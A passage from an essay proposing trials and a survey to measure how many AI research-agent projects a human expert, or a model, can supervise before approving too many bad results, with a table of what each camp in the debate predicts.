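In these figures, the expert is assumed to approve every acceptable result. The number of good results keeps rising with the number of projects, so an expert with 20 projects would look the most productive. But more than half of the results this expert approved would be unusable, and someone else would have to identify them.

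A sensible limit would be the largest number of projects at which at most one in five signed-off results is unacceptable. In this example the limit is ten, the same number as in the human-led statement. The organizers could plant known errors in some reports and count how many the experts catch as they get busier.

The experts should deal directly with each project's agents. Letting some of them use a lead agent to read the reports first would add a useful comparison, but it would also make the group partly AI-led. Repeating the trial with a model as the supervisor would show whether its limit is higher than a person's. It probably is, because a model doesn't need to sleep.

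### Asking ordinary research groups

A survey would show how many groups actually work this way, which the trials would not. Researchers would draw a random sample of groups from department lists and ask each how many separate projects agents worked on in its last full working week, how many hours people spent supervising the agents, and whether the group used the results. Each group that claimed to run ten or more projects would submit one, chosen at random, to the blind judges.

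If everyone replied, about 300 answers would be enough to estimate a share of 25% to within five points, but people rarely reply to surveys. Cook and colleagues got usable answers from one in seven of the British biologists they emailed. If a similar survey had the same response rate, and half of those who replied said they directed ten agents, the true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Enthusiasts would presumably be more likely to reply, which would make the survey overstate the share.

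It would be better to choose 300 groups and pay them to take part. If 80% answered and 30% of those said yes, the share of yes answers among all 300 would be between 24% and 44%, depending on how the rest would have answered. That range is wide but would still rule out most of the extreme views.

The survey should also record each group's size and how many undergraduates it takes, and it should be repeated with the same groups every six months. This would test both Lemire's prediction of smaller teams and the worry that professors are taking on fewer beginners.

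### What each side should expect

The predictions below follow from positions people have taken, but nobody has stated them in this form. The column for one person directing many agents is based on the positions of Schwartz, Matsen and Hall; the column for AI supervision, on those of Gusev, Bernal Neira and Long; and the column for close supervision, on those of Abdelmoneum and colleagues and Trevor.

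| Result | One person can direct many agents | An AI can supervise | Agents need close supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert compared with nobody | Expert clearly better | Little difference (Gusev and Bernal Neira) | Expert far better |
| Expert compared with novice | Expert better, unless a program can check the results | Little difference | Expert far better |
| Model compared with expert | Expert better | About equal | Expert far better |
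| Model compared with nobody | Model somewhat better | Model clearly better (Long), or little difference (Gusev and Bernal Neira) | Little difference |
| Ratings of proposed problems | Heads of groups higher | About equal | Heads of groups much higher |
| Ten projects instead of five | Slightly more bad results signed off | The same for people, but no change for a model | Many more bad results signed off |
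| Survey at the end of 2027 | 25% of groups or more | 25% or more, with little supervision | Well below 25% |

Hall should change his mind about having each scholar supervise dozens of agents if experts approve far more bad work when supervising ten projects than when supervising five. He could still defend the plan in cases where a program can check the work. If the model supervised as well as the experts and its proposals were rated as highly as theirs, he would have to reconsider his "not yet" about automating himself.

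Gusev and Bernal Neira should change their minds about guidance if agents supervised by experts scored 20 points higher than the same agents working unsupervised on the same budget. That would suggest that their own supervision failed because of how they did it or because of the models they had at the time. If the unsupervised agents did equally well, the result would support Gusev and Bernal Neira but weaken the case for Long's system, which was built on the assumption that research needs a supervisor.

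For the sceptics, the most relevant result is the share of projects that are acceptable with little or no supervision when no program can score the work. If that share reached half, Abdelmoneum and colleagues could drop the "not yet" for student-sized projects. Trevor doubts that we could tell when an agent no longer needs supervision. A trial like this would be one way to tell, though only for the model it tested.

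Forecasters should all write down their predictions as percentages before the trial starts, because people who say afterwards that they expected a result are much less convincing. Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for such predictions. Their median estimate of a paper's chance of earning at least a weak accept was 30%, and neither paper earned one. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and the agents fixed all but one.

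The trial could also be inconclusive. If fewer than 10% or more than 90% of projects were acceptable, whoever supervised them, the supervisors would have had little chance to make a difference. A pilot of about twenty should show whether the projects are too hard or too easy.
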